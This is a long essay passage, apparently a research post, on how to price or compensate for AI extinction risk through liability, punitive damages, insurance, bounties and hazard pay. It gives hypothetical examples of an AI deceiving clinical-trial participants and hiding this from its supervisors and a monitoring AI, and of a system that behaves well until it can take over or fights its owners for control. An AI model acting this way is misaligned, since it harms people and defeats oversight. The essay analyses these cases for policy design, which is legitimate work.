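A run that produces a good tool for finding flaws in later, more dangerous models might lower the total risk. A consistent rule would pay its developer $83 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe removed, and every developer would claim to qualify. A flat charge on computing, by contrast, would tax safety experiments at the same rate as everything else. In Leigh's framework, extinction risk rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. Ideally the charge would fall only on dangerous capability, but a single run often adds to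 both stocks.

These problems matter more than any doubt about the VSL. Forecasts of the risk from AI as a whole differ by several orders of magnitude, and estimates for a single run would vary at least as much. A fee on very large runs might still be worthwhile, but we can't yet use the social-cost method to set its size.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Under liability, no one has to price every run in advance. A company that must pay for whatever harm its systems do has a reason to look for the cheapest ways to prevent that harm, and it knows more about its systems than a regulator does. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a payment meant to leave victims as well off as if the injury had never happened.

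Liability works only if somebody can sue and the company can pay. After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs, courts or company. Liability can also fail after a smaller disaster. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil considers a system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. A company worth $500 billion would go bankrupt and leave 95% of that unpaid, so its owners have a financial reason to consider only a twentieth of the harm. Insurance does not make up the shortfall. Econofact, citing the Financial Times, notes that in 2025 OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance for emerging AI risks as it might need for the lawsuits it could face.

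Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, when a system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' losses) equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe the company risked.

The example in Weil's article is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages are $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

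0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

or $20 million in punitive damages for each of the 100 participants.

The example works as it stands only if the company could count on the smaller harm happening. If just one deployment in ten led to a lawsuit of this kind, the company would expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion, and it would still bear too little of the risk. Weil's general formula deals with this:

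punitive award to a plaintiff = N × (C / T) × (E / A).

N is the expected cost of the uninsurable catastrophe, C is the plaintiff's own loss, and T is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected to cause. With C at $100,000 and T at $10 million, each plaintiff gets a hundredth of N, or $20 million. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, T would be $1 million, and each award would rise to a tenth of N, or $200 million.

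In the last term, E measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and A is the average of E over all the harm the system might do. An injury caused by a system deceiving its supervisors would get a high E, because preventing such deception would also make worse outcomes less likely, while an injury caused by a mistyped dose would get a low E. Without this term, companies could save money by eliminating small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

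Applied to extinction, the formula soon produces awards that are also impossible to pay. For an added risk of one in a million, N is $83 billion at the US VSL, or $830 million for each of the 100 participants. Even if it were certain to face a suit, a company with $500 billion could pay in full only for added risks up to about six in a million. Above that, it would go bankrupt before paying the full award, which again weakens the incentive. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. A company could not deploy a system unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital of its own. For large risks this amounts to a ban, and insurers and investors would decide how large a risk must be for the ban to apply.

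### Objections to the damages rule

US law would have to change, because courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and most AI accidents will involve neither. Courts are also wary, on due process grounds, of awards many times larger than the harm done. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200. Weil replies that punitive damages exist because compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which is the problem here. State courts can drop the recklessness requirement, and some precedents support high multiples. But Weil would prefer legislation, because companies have to know the rule before they make decisions, and courts can announce it only once a case reaches them.

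It is harder to see how a jury could arrive at 0.2%. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but argues that every policy on AI risk needs some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to guess before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury hears experts from both sides discuss a specific system that has failed in a specific way.

The first half of this reply is right, but the second is weaker. Under Weil's own rule, the award should reflect what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the release, so the jury has to set aside much of what the accident revealed. Experts can learn from the accident which routes to catastrophe to examine, but they would still be guessing how likely each one was. And a regulator who guesses wrong can revise the rule for everyone, while different juries might give very different figures for the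 same model.

Weil also wants liability to be strict, meaning that a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under the usual negligence standard, a developer isn't liable once it follows established practice, which for advanced AI is not good enough. Strict liability rewards a company for inventing better practices. Another worry is that liability would slow down useful work. If AI benefits people who don't pay for it, Weil would subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting developers ignore the risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a similar combination of strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and wider punitive damages.

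Weil concedes that the scheme needs near misses, which is its most important limit for extinction risk. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could take over, no smaller case would reach a court first, and a developer who expected this would have nothing to fear from the rule. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this pattern, but a system clever enough to be a serious extinction threat would have good reason not to reveal itself early. The rule is therefore probably weakest against the worst harms. It also depends on foreign courts, since a developer can move abroad and its new home country may refuse to enforce the judgment.

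Trout (2024) proposes collecting the money before any accident. The government would promise to cover AI disasters and charge developers of large models a compulsory fee based on the risk each one poses. This doesn't require a near miss, but it again requires estimating the added risk in advance. Trout also points out that after human extinction, a government couldn't pay any more than a bankrupt company could.

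Another proposal, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, would let investors set the price. Developers would issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. This could work for a cyberattack, but it would not price extinction, because investors would die whether or not they had bought the bonds and so would ask for no extra interest to cover that risk.

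### Multipliers and bounties

The economist Robin Hanson avoids probabilities altogether. Hanson's *Foom Liability* concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. The scenario requires so many things to go wrong together that Hanson expects many partial versions for every complete one. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, for example. Hanson would hold owners strictly liable for these partial versions, require them to carry insurance, and set damages at

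D = (M + H) × Fᴺ.

H is the harm to the victims, and M is a fixed amount added to it. N is the number of the following eight conditions that helped cause the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, stole other people's property, or had owners who monitored it negligently. Each condition that contributed multiplies the damages by F.

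In the clinical trial example, if M is $1 million and three of the conditions contributed, the damages are $11 million × 2³, or $88 million, when F is 2. When F is 5, they are nearly $1.4 billion. If all eight conditions contributed, the damages are $2.8 billion when F is 2 and $4.3 trillion when F is 5.

A jury could much more easily decide whether a system deceived its owners than estimate the chance of extinction, and companies could see in advance which behaviour would cost them most. But the difficult part is now setting F, and Hanson leaves its value for others to argue about. The eight conditions also count equally, although fighting for control is surely a worse sign than being able to do many tasks. AI agents that handle a wide range of work are now ordinary products, so a routine accident could meet two of the conditions and, with F at 5, cost its owner 25 times the harm. Eliezer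 Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thought the scheme could help if every country enforced it.

A reply also titled *Foom Liability*, posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first thought foom liability would amount to a near-total ban, but on reflection preferred liability to a pause, because whoever had to pay would have a strong incentive to study the risks carefully.

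Hanson has also proposed a general system of law enforcement in which anyone who proves a violation collects the fine as a bounty, and everyone must carry insurance to pay such fines. The fine equals the expected harm divided by the chance of being caught. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies this to AI, using the VSL to put the expected harm of a one-in-a-million risk at $82 billion. If bounty hunters caught half of all violations, the fine would be $164 billion.

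The site then abandons this formula, concluding that fines of that size are not credible and that much smaller ones would be enough to make talented people choose another career. It suggests a fine of about $1 million for developing a new frontier model, which bounty hunters could claim again whenever the work continued, perhaps from each person every day. For a company with 1,000 researchers, daily fines on each would total $365 billion a year, more than the formula required.

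The bounty, by contrast, is meant to stop the work. A fine that enforces a ban only has to exceed what the offender would gain, so its size doesn't depend on the VSL. A charge meant to let worthwhile projects go ahead while stopping the others has to match the harm, so setting it requires an estimate of the added risk.

### Estimating losses before a disaster

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares extreme losses from terrorism with private insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Another scenario, an attack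 on nuclear power plants, produced an estimate of more than $240 billion.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to run the same exercise for AI. They expect the objection that AI disasters are too varied and too large, and answer that people regarded terrorism as uninsurable in 2001. Insurers already know how to estimate the losses from an epidemic or a failed power grid, whatever caused it. Carpenter and colleagues also think that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

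The terrorism exercise produces loss estimates but no probabilities. An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to estimate both. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. Repeating this would gradually identify disasters that nobody had imagined. *Dark Speculation* treats these unimagined disasters as the main difficulty with AI. An insurer pricing a new drug knows what liver failure looks like and needs only its frequency, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI.

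Underwriters have no more data than anyone else on the frequency of extinction, so their probabilities would still be judgements. Their loss estimates would also need adjusting, because insurers report what they would pay out. In a 2024 scenario involving a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, the Treasury let insurers assume that claims for injured workers were limited to medical costs. An estimate of the social cost would have to add the deaths, valued at the VSL.

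For extinction, multiplying the population by the VSL gives a loss figure that no insurer could improve on. Estimating the loss would be more useful for disasters with survivors, because it requires working out how many people would die and what would stop working. Weil's $1 trillion figure for such a disaster is made up. The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so replacing Weil's figure with a considered estimate would be cheap.

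## Whether the figures could set compensation for those exposed

A charge on developers would normally go to a government, and punitive damages would go to the few people a system had already hurt. Most of the people who bear the risk would get nothing. Someone might therefore propose paying them directly, at the rate that dangerous jobs pay. The argument would run:

1. Workers accept a higher risk of death in return for extra pay.
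2. The extra pay shows how much money makes a given risk acceptable.
3. So if a developer paid everyone that much for the risk it added, the risk would be acceptable.

At a VSL of $10 million, an American would get $1,000 for an added extinction risk of 1 in 10,000.

### People who never took the job

Wages can show what price workers put on a risk only if they "understand the risk and voluntarily accept" the more dangerous job, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank that favours stronger regulation. A roofer can turn down a dangerous job, ask for more money, or quit, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. Compensating people for that risk with a figure based on wages would be like taking someone's car and leaving its market price, when the owner never agreed to sell and may have wanted more.

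A government can agree to some risks on its citizens' behalf. For example, voters have never individually approved the aircraft that fly over their houses, and few people think this wrongs them. But the United States can't agree on behalf of people in Burundi, who would face the same risk from an American company's model.

The second step is also in doubt. In *Risk without reward*, Gelman relays a paper in which Peter Dorman and Les Boden dispute the view that workplaces need little safety regulation because higher wages already fully compensate workers for the danger. If wages don't fully compensate workers, a payment based on those wages would be too small even for roofers.

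Paying everyone an average amount would also undercompensate some people. Suppose half of a town's residents have a VSL of $5 million and the other half $15 million. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the first group would accept $500 and the second would want $1,500. Paying everyone the average of $1,000 costs as much as paying each person what they want, but it leaves half the town worse off. Employers avoid this problem by hiring the people who mind danger least, whereas an AI developer exposes everyone, including people who would refuse any sum. Asking each person to name a price wouldn't solve this, because everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

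People also usually ask for more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it, often several times more. In standard theory the two amounts should be almost equal for a small risk, so people seem to object to having a new danger imposed on them as well as to its size. A VSL based on what people say they would pay for safety, such as Britain's, would therefore be a worse guide to compensation than one based on wage premiums, which are payments for accepting risk. Even in theory, the gap widens as the risk grows, and for a large enough risk no sum would be adequate compensation.

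The average premium is therefore closer to a minimum than to a fair price. It might satisfy a typical person facing a small risk, if that person had a choice.

### Deterrence and compensation

W. Kip Viscusi did much to persuade US agencies to adopt the VSL. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration was defending a rule on labelling hazardous chemicals, and had valued the lives the rule would save at medical costs plus lost earnings. Viscusi's report for the Labor Department used the VSL instead, which raised the estimated benefits about tenfold. The government issued the rule the day after the report reached the White House.

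Yet Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, argues that courts should not compensate families at the VSL. The VSL is a guide to how much to spend on preventing a death (deterrence), whereas compensation concerns how much money the family should have afterward (insurance). Suppose a product has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing its buyer, who has a VSL of $5 million. The buyer would pay $500 to remove the danger. But few buyers would pay an extra $500 so that their families received $5 million if the product killed them, and most people buy far less than $5 million of life insurance. The VSL includes the buyer's own enjoyment of being alive, which a payment to the family can't restore. If courts awarded $5 million, companies would raise their prices, and customers would in effect be buying too much insurance.

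American courts mostly follow the insurance approach. Posner and Sunstein, in *Dollars and Death*, find it puzzling that tort law in most states counts lost income and excludes the victim's lost enjoyment of life, while regulators use a fixed VSL and ignore lost income. Some courts have let economists testify about lost enjoyment, called "hedonic damages". Smith Economics' *Hedonic Damages in Personal Injury and Wrongful Death Litigation*, written by an expert witness who gives such testimony, traces the practice to a 1985 civil rights case, Sherrod v. Berry, and describes its use as growing rapidly. According to Viscusi, the practice never became standard.

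Viscusi would use the VSL to decide whether a company was negligent. With a VSL of $5 million, a company should have made a safety improvement that cost $3 million per life saved, but not one that cost $8 million. In *Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages*, Viscusi and Hersch propose that when a wrongful death warrants punitive damages, the total award should equal the VSL. If a family's own loss were $2 million and the VSL $10 million, the punitive part would be $8 million. Weil's formula for near misses applies the same idea of deterrence to deaths that have not happened.

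Juries may object to this reasoning. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu $4.8 billion in punitive damages, partly because a General Motors engineer had compared the cost of preventing such fires with the value of the lives lost. The award came to $800 million a person, roughly a hundred times the VSL. Viscusi then gave similar cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They imposed larger punitive damages on a company that valued life at $3 million, the figure they were told the government used, than on one that used a small fraction of that. Juries might also punish a developer that published its own estimate of the extinction risk and put a price on it. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) recommends legal protection for companies' risk analyses and higher values for the lives in them.

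The largest modern test of public compensation followed the attacks of September 2001. Congress created a fund that paid for each victim's lost earnings and for the suffering involved, minus life insurance and similar payments. The families of 2,880 people who died received $6 billion. In exchange they gave up most rights to sue. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report*, give the totals by the victim's income, from which these averages follow:

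| Victim's yearly income | Deaths | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $0.8 million |
| Under $25,000 | 163 | $1.1 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.5 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.3 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.4 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.7 million |
| $1 million or more | 77 | $5.9 million |

The overall average was $2.08 million, about a third of the $6.1 million that the EPA was then using to value a life. Individual awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, came to doubt this design. Firefighters' widows asked why they were getting less than stockbrokers' widows, and families who had bought life insurance resented having it deducted from their awards. Feinberg concluded that a future fund might do better to pay every family the same amount, though he admitted that this would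 be "rough justice".

### Money that arrives in time

Neither courts nor a fund could pay anyone after extinction. Viscusi's objection concerns money paid after a death. People receive hazard pay while they are alive, and Viscusi accepts that the VSL measures this trade of money for risk when the risk is small. The distinction between deterrence and compensation therefore allows paying everyone in advance, but it rules out copying the institutions that normally compensate for death, since they all pay the survivors.

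The money also has to be useful before the danger arrives. If the danger is ten years away, $1,000 buys the same things it always does. If it is a month away, people can still spend the money, but anything they put into a pension or a child's education is useful only if they survive. In the lecture *How to value a person's life*, John Broome, a philosopher trained in economics, makes the related point that the less likely people are to live to spend their compensation, the more of it they need.

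A developer could instead promise to pay people once the danger had passed. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 and people trust the promise, it is worth almost as much to them beforehand as cash. But if the disaster happened, everyone would die unpaid. Paying first is also a real deterrent, because the developer has to find the money before it acts.

Paying in advance doesn't guarantee that the money comes from the developer. If AI companies raised prices to cover the payments, their customers would be funding their own compensation. The population as a whole would gain only if the money came from the companies' owners or from extra output that the AI makes possible.

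### Whether the poor should get less

If payments varied with income, an American would get $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and a person in Burundi, where the VSL is $45,000, would get $4.50.

Governments have already disputed figures like these. *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Broome, 2024) describes a 1995 report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which suggested, as a first approximation, that the value of a statistical life was proportional to a country's income. Poor countries' governments objected to the implication that one American life was worth about 20 Indian ones, and after months of argument they won changes to the summary. The report's economists had meant only to describe what people would pay, and had said that policymakers could give more weight to the poor when adding up the values. The EPA's 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon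 used similar values without such weights, so it counts one Swiss death about as much as 20 Bangladeshi deaths.

The EPA defended this with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. In Broome's counterexample, a rich man can see a poor man's hovel from his house and would pay enough to persuade the poor man to move. If someone moves the hovel without paying the poor man, the rich man gets a slightly better view and the poor man has to live in a worse neighbourhood. Economists had also shown by 1955 that the criterion and its main repair could produce contradictory rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

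That objection is much weaker against actual compensation. If people in Burundi actually received $4.50 each and were willing to accept it, they would be no worse off by their own judgement. The sum is small because a dollar matters more to someone with little money, and it doesn't imply that their lives are worth less. This is the best defence of income-based payments.

Income-based payments would still let a developer profit from other people's poverty. If everyone in Burundi lost half their income, the developer would owe them half as much for the same danger. With a local hazard, such as a toxic waste dump, these payments also give a company a reason to choose a poor neighbourhood. Extinction risk doesn't create that incentive, because a developer can't choose who is exposed.

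A single value would treat everyone alike, but equal payments would either cost far more in total or be too small for the rich to accept. Paying everyone in the world $1,000 would cost $8.3 trillion, over six times as much as paying in proportion to income. Dividing that smaller, income-based total equally would give each person about $157, less than a sixth of what Americans would accept.

Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, shows that whether a uniform value helps poor people depends on who pays. Suppose poor people's own VSL is $1 million and the government uses $10 million. If others fund the protection, poor people receive safety measures costing up to $100 for a risk they would have paid $10 to avoid. If they must buy the protection themselves, through more expensive cars for example, they lose up to $90. Compensation from developers resembles the first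 case, so a uniform value should favour poor people unless the cost ends a service they want. A farmer in Burundi, for example, might gain $50 a year from AI advice on crops and accept 45 cents as compensation for a risk of 1 in 100,000. The farmer loses if a uniform payment of $100 per person makes the service too expensive to offer.

Broome would assume that a year of healthy life is equally good for everyone, then weight each person's money by how much good it does them. The weights have to apply to all goods, because raising only the value of safety would lead governments to buy protection for poor people who would rather have food. Cash avoids part of this problem because recipients can buy food instead. Income-based sums may be enough to show that poor people would accept a risk, but they are a bad measure of the harm it does.

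### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, has proposed charging developers in roughly this way. Soares's *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) starts from the principle that people should pay for the damage they cause. Soares calls it theft with extra steps when someone who has no insurance and can't cover the possible damage keeps the gains from a gamble while others bear the losses.

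Ordinary insurance could not compensate people for the end of the world, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Apocalypse insurance would therefore pay each endangered person now, in exchange for the risk imposed on them. Soares compares this risk to that of an aircraft crashing into your house. A strict libertarian could bill airlines a tiny amount for that risk, which would encourage them to build safer planes. The risk from AI is large and everyone bears it, so Soares expects the right premium to be more than reckless developers could pay.

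Soares doesn't offer this as a workable policy, and the post leaves open how to assess the risk and whether future people should have a claim. Soares favours a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by governments, and aims the argument at people who oppose a shutdown on free-market grounds.

The simplest of several objections from readers was that a payment made in advance isn't insurance. That is true, and "hazard pay" would be a better name, but the objection doesn't affect the argument.

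A more serious problem is that nobody can observe the probability that sets the premium. Soares suggests large prediction markets, but these would fail, as catastrophe bonds would, because nobody would survive to collect.

Another objection was that some people would refuse any sum. One reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but after acquiring $50 million would refuse the same risk at any price. If everyone had to agree, one such person could block a project for the whole world. Soares might welcome that veto at a risk of 16%, but it would be hard to defend at one in a million, because the same rule would ground every aircraft. A workable scheme would have to overrule some people, so it would no longer be a voluntary trade.

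Libertarians objected to the principle. Murray Rothbard, one of the movement's main theorists, held that force is justified only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct", and extinction from AI is none of these. Others feared that officials with the power to bill people for speculative harms would use it against anything they disliked. This fear is reasonable, but waiting until the threat is immediate would leave no time to act.

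### What developers could pay

The table shows how long it would take a leading AI company to compensate everyone on earth if it took in $50 billion a year and spent all of it on the payments.

| Added risk | Bill, VSL in proportion to income | Time to earn it | Bill, US VSL for all | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1.3 billion | 10 days | $8.3 billion | 2 months |
| 1 in 1 million | $13 billion | 3 months | $83 billion | 20 months |
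| 1 in 100,000 | $130 billion | 2.6 years | $830 billion | 17 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 trillion | 26 years | $8.3 trillion | 166 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 trillion | 260 years | $83 trillion | 1,660 years |

A full year's revenue would compensate people for an added risk of about 4 in a million at the lower rate and 0.6 in a million at the higher one. Much of that revenue would go on chips and staff, so the company could afford to compensate them for far less risk than that.

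One reader of Soares's post tried the calculation for the whole industry, using superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its output, spread the payments over 77 years, and got about $100 billion a year, noting that this left out the value of human life. Using a VSL proportional to income raises the figure to about $640 billion a year.

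These bills show that no company could pay the public enough cash to agree to a risk anywhere near the AI researchers' median estimate. Such a risk might still be worth taking, because a project could be worth more to humanity than the bill while its developer captured only a small part of that value.

### Payment in services, health or shares

Developers might argue that their cheap and useful products already compensate the public, but only the benefit that depends on taking the risk should count. If an American would pay $200 a year more for an AI service than it costs, that benefit offsets an added yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 at a VSL of $10 million. If a safer, older model would provide $180 of the $200, only the remaining $20 counts, which offsets a risk of 1 in 500,000. People who don't use the service get nothing from it, and some will lose their jobs to it.

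Longer life is a more promising form of compensation than cash. A 40-year-old with 40 years left loses an average of a day and a half of life to an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, and about five months to a risk of 1%. Medical advances could plausibly add that much to life expectancy without any cash payments. A gain in health also means as much to a poor person as to a rich one, if both can get the treatment.

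But no developer can promise the treatments. If they fail, the public has taken the risk without getting the benefit, and if specialised AI would have found them anyway, they don't count as a benefit of the riskier system. An 80-year-old may not live long enough to benefit. An average gain of five months also does not change each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe, and someone who mainly wants their children to survive may not think the trade is fair.

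Shares in AI companies could give people more money than revenue could. If a company worth $1 trillion gave all its stock to the public, the shares would compensate for an added risk of 1 in 13,000 if payments were in proportion to income, or 1 in 83,000 if everyone were paid at the US VSL. People could sell the shares before the danger arrived, but if everyone were selling, the company's value would soon fall below $1 trillion.

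Soares considers letting developers pay with a share of the value their technology eventually creates. Without some such arrangement, the premium might prevent a project with a 0.38% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of utopia. But a reader pointed out a loophole. Suppose OpenAI planned to keep 10% of the universe after building superintelligence and leave the rest to humanity. It could pay its premium by offering humanity 91% instead of 90%. The extra 1% is nominally worth more than any cash premium, yet the company has given up nothing today and the danger is the same. A reasonable compromise would be to accept only claims that people can sell for cash now.

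### Objections to pricing lives at all

Some philosophers think the mistake comes earlier, in valuing deaths by what people accept for risk. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, considers a government project that will certainly kill someone. If that person knew they would die, they would refuse any finite sum, since money is useless to them once they are dead. If the government asks before anyone knows who will die, everyone accepts a modest payment, and the project goes ahead. Suppose a computer has already put the victims' names in a sealed box. Opening the box would stop the project, so the government's case depends on keeping it shut. By the same method, a project that kills a thousand unknown people looks better than one that kills a single known person.

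Broome concludes only that money can't measure the loss of life, not that every project that causes deaths is wrong. Similarly, no quantity of roses could compensate someone for a serious injury, but this doesn't mean that avoiding injury is infinitely valuable.

Extinction differs from Broome's cases because there is no hidden list of victims. If a release adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, then 9,999 times out of 10,000 it kills nobody, and everyone keeps the money. People don't know whether the disaster will happen, and some of that ignorance may still resemble the sealed box. Whether a model will act against its developers could depend on facts that further testing would reveal, and a company that paid the public before doing those tests would be taking advantage of their ignorance. This is a good argument for requiring the tests first, whatever the payment.

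The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to reading wages as prices for life. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argues that people often take dangerous jobs because they have families to support and few other options. A miner who does this may be acting out of duty, and hasn't agreed that anyone else may endanger miners at the same price. Anderson also thinks that when people decide together as citizens what risks to allow, they can reasonably want something different from what they settle for as individuals in a market.

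In *The $6.1 Million Question*, Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that the EPA misread the wage studies behind its $6.1 million figure, which they think support at least $9 million to $11 million. They would object to a corrected figure too, because they reject "the entire enterprise of monetizing life".

Sunstein defends the VSL by arguing that officials can't avoid putting a value on reducing risk and can only choose which value to use. A regulator who chooses one limit on pollution over a stricter one has decided that the extra safety isn't worth its cost, even if no one writes down a figure. This seems right about regulation, and it applies to AI too, since a government that permits a release has accepted some level of risk. But an argument for using the VSL to make decisions doesn't show that a company may impose a risk on people as long as it pays them.

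In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considers a rule that lets people violate others' rights if they compensate them fully. One problem is that people who know anyone may harm them for a fee will live in dread, and compensating one victim doesn't cover everyone else's anxiety. Another is that full compensation leaves the victim exactly as well off as before, so whoever caused the harm keeps all the profit. Suppose a release would earn $500 billion and the income-based VSL bill for its risk is $13 billion. Payment of that bill would leave the public no better off and the developer $487 billion richer. In a voluntary deal, people could have held out for a share of the $487 billion.

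Nozick also thought that people may be owed compensation when others stop them from taking risks. For example, he thought a society that forbids people with epilepsy to drive should help them with the cost of getting around. An AI company might make the same claim if it were banned from training a frontier model. The claim looks weak, because Nozick had in mind people whom a ban would put at a disadvantage in ordinary life, and training a frontier model is not an ordinary activity.

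Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects, and they don't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. They disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or by how people end up (the ex post view). *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a hazard that officials can release over Florida, where it will certainly cost one man, Bob Johnson, a leg, or over California, where it gives each of 40 million people a small chance of death. Suppose that chance is one in a million. On the ex ante view, no Californian has as strong a complaint as Johnson, so officials should release the hazard over California. On the ex post view, about 40 Californians will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than Johnson.

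James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the resulting dilemma. The ex post view makes it hard to justify most public policy, since nearly every road or power line eventually kills someone. The ex ante view permits such projects, but then it is unclear how the view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

On the ex ante view, payment can help justify imposing a risk of extinction. Each person can ask what they get in return for their share of the risk, and a large enough benefit answers the complaint of anyone who would have accepted that trade, though not of anyone who would have refused it. On the ex post view, everyone has the gravest possible complaint if the disaster happens, and having received $1,000 hardly weakens it.

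People often justify everyday risks such as driving partly on the ground that victims will be compensated for their injuries. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why they should be. If that later compensation is part of what makes driving permissible, extinction risk lacks the same justification even at very low probabilities. A driver's insurer can pay an injured pedestrian or the family of one who dies, but extinction would leave no one to pay, so a developer could only pay beforehand, to people who had no way of refusing.
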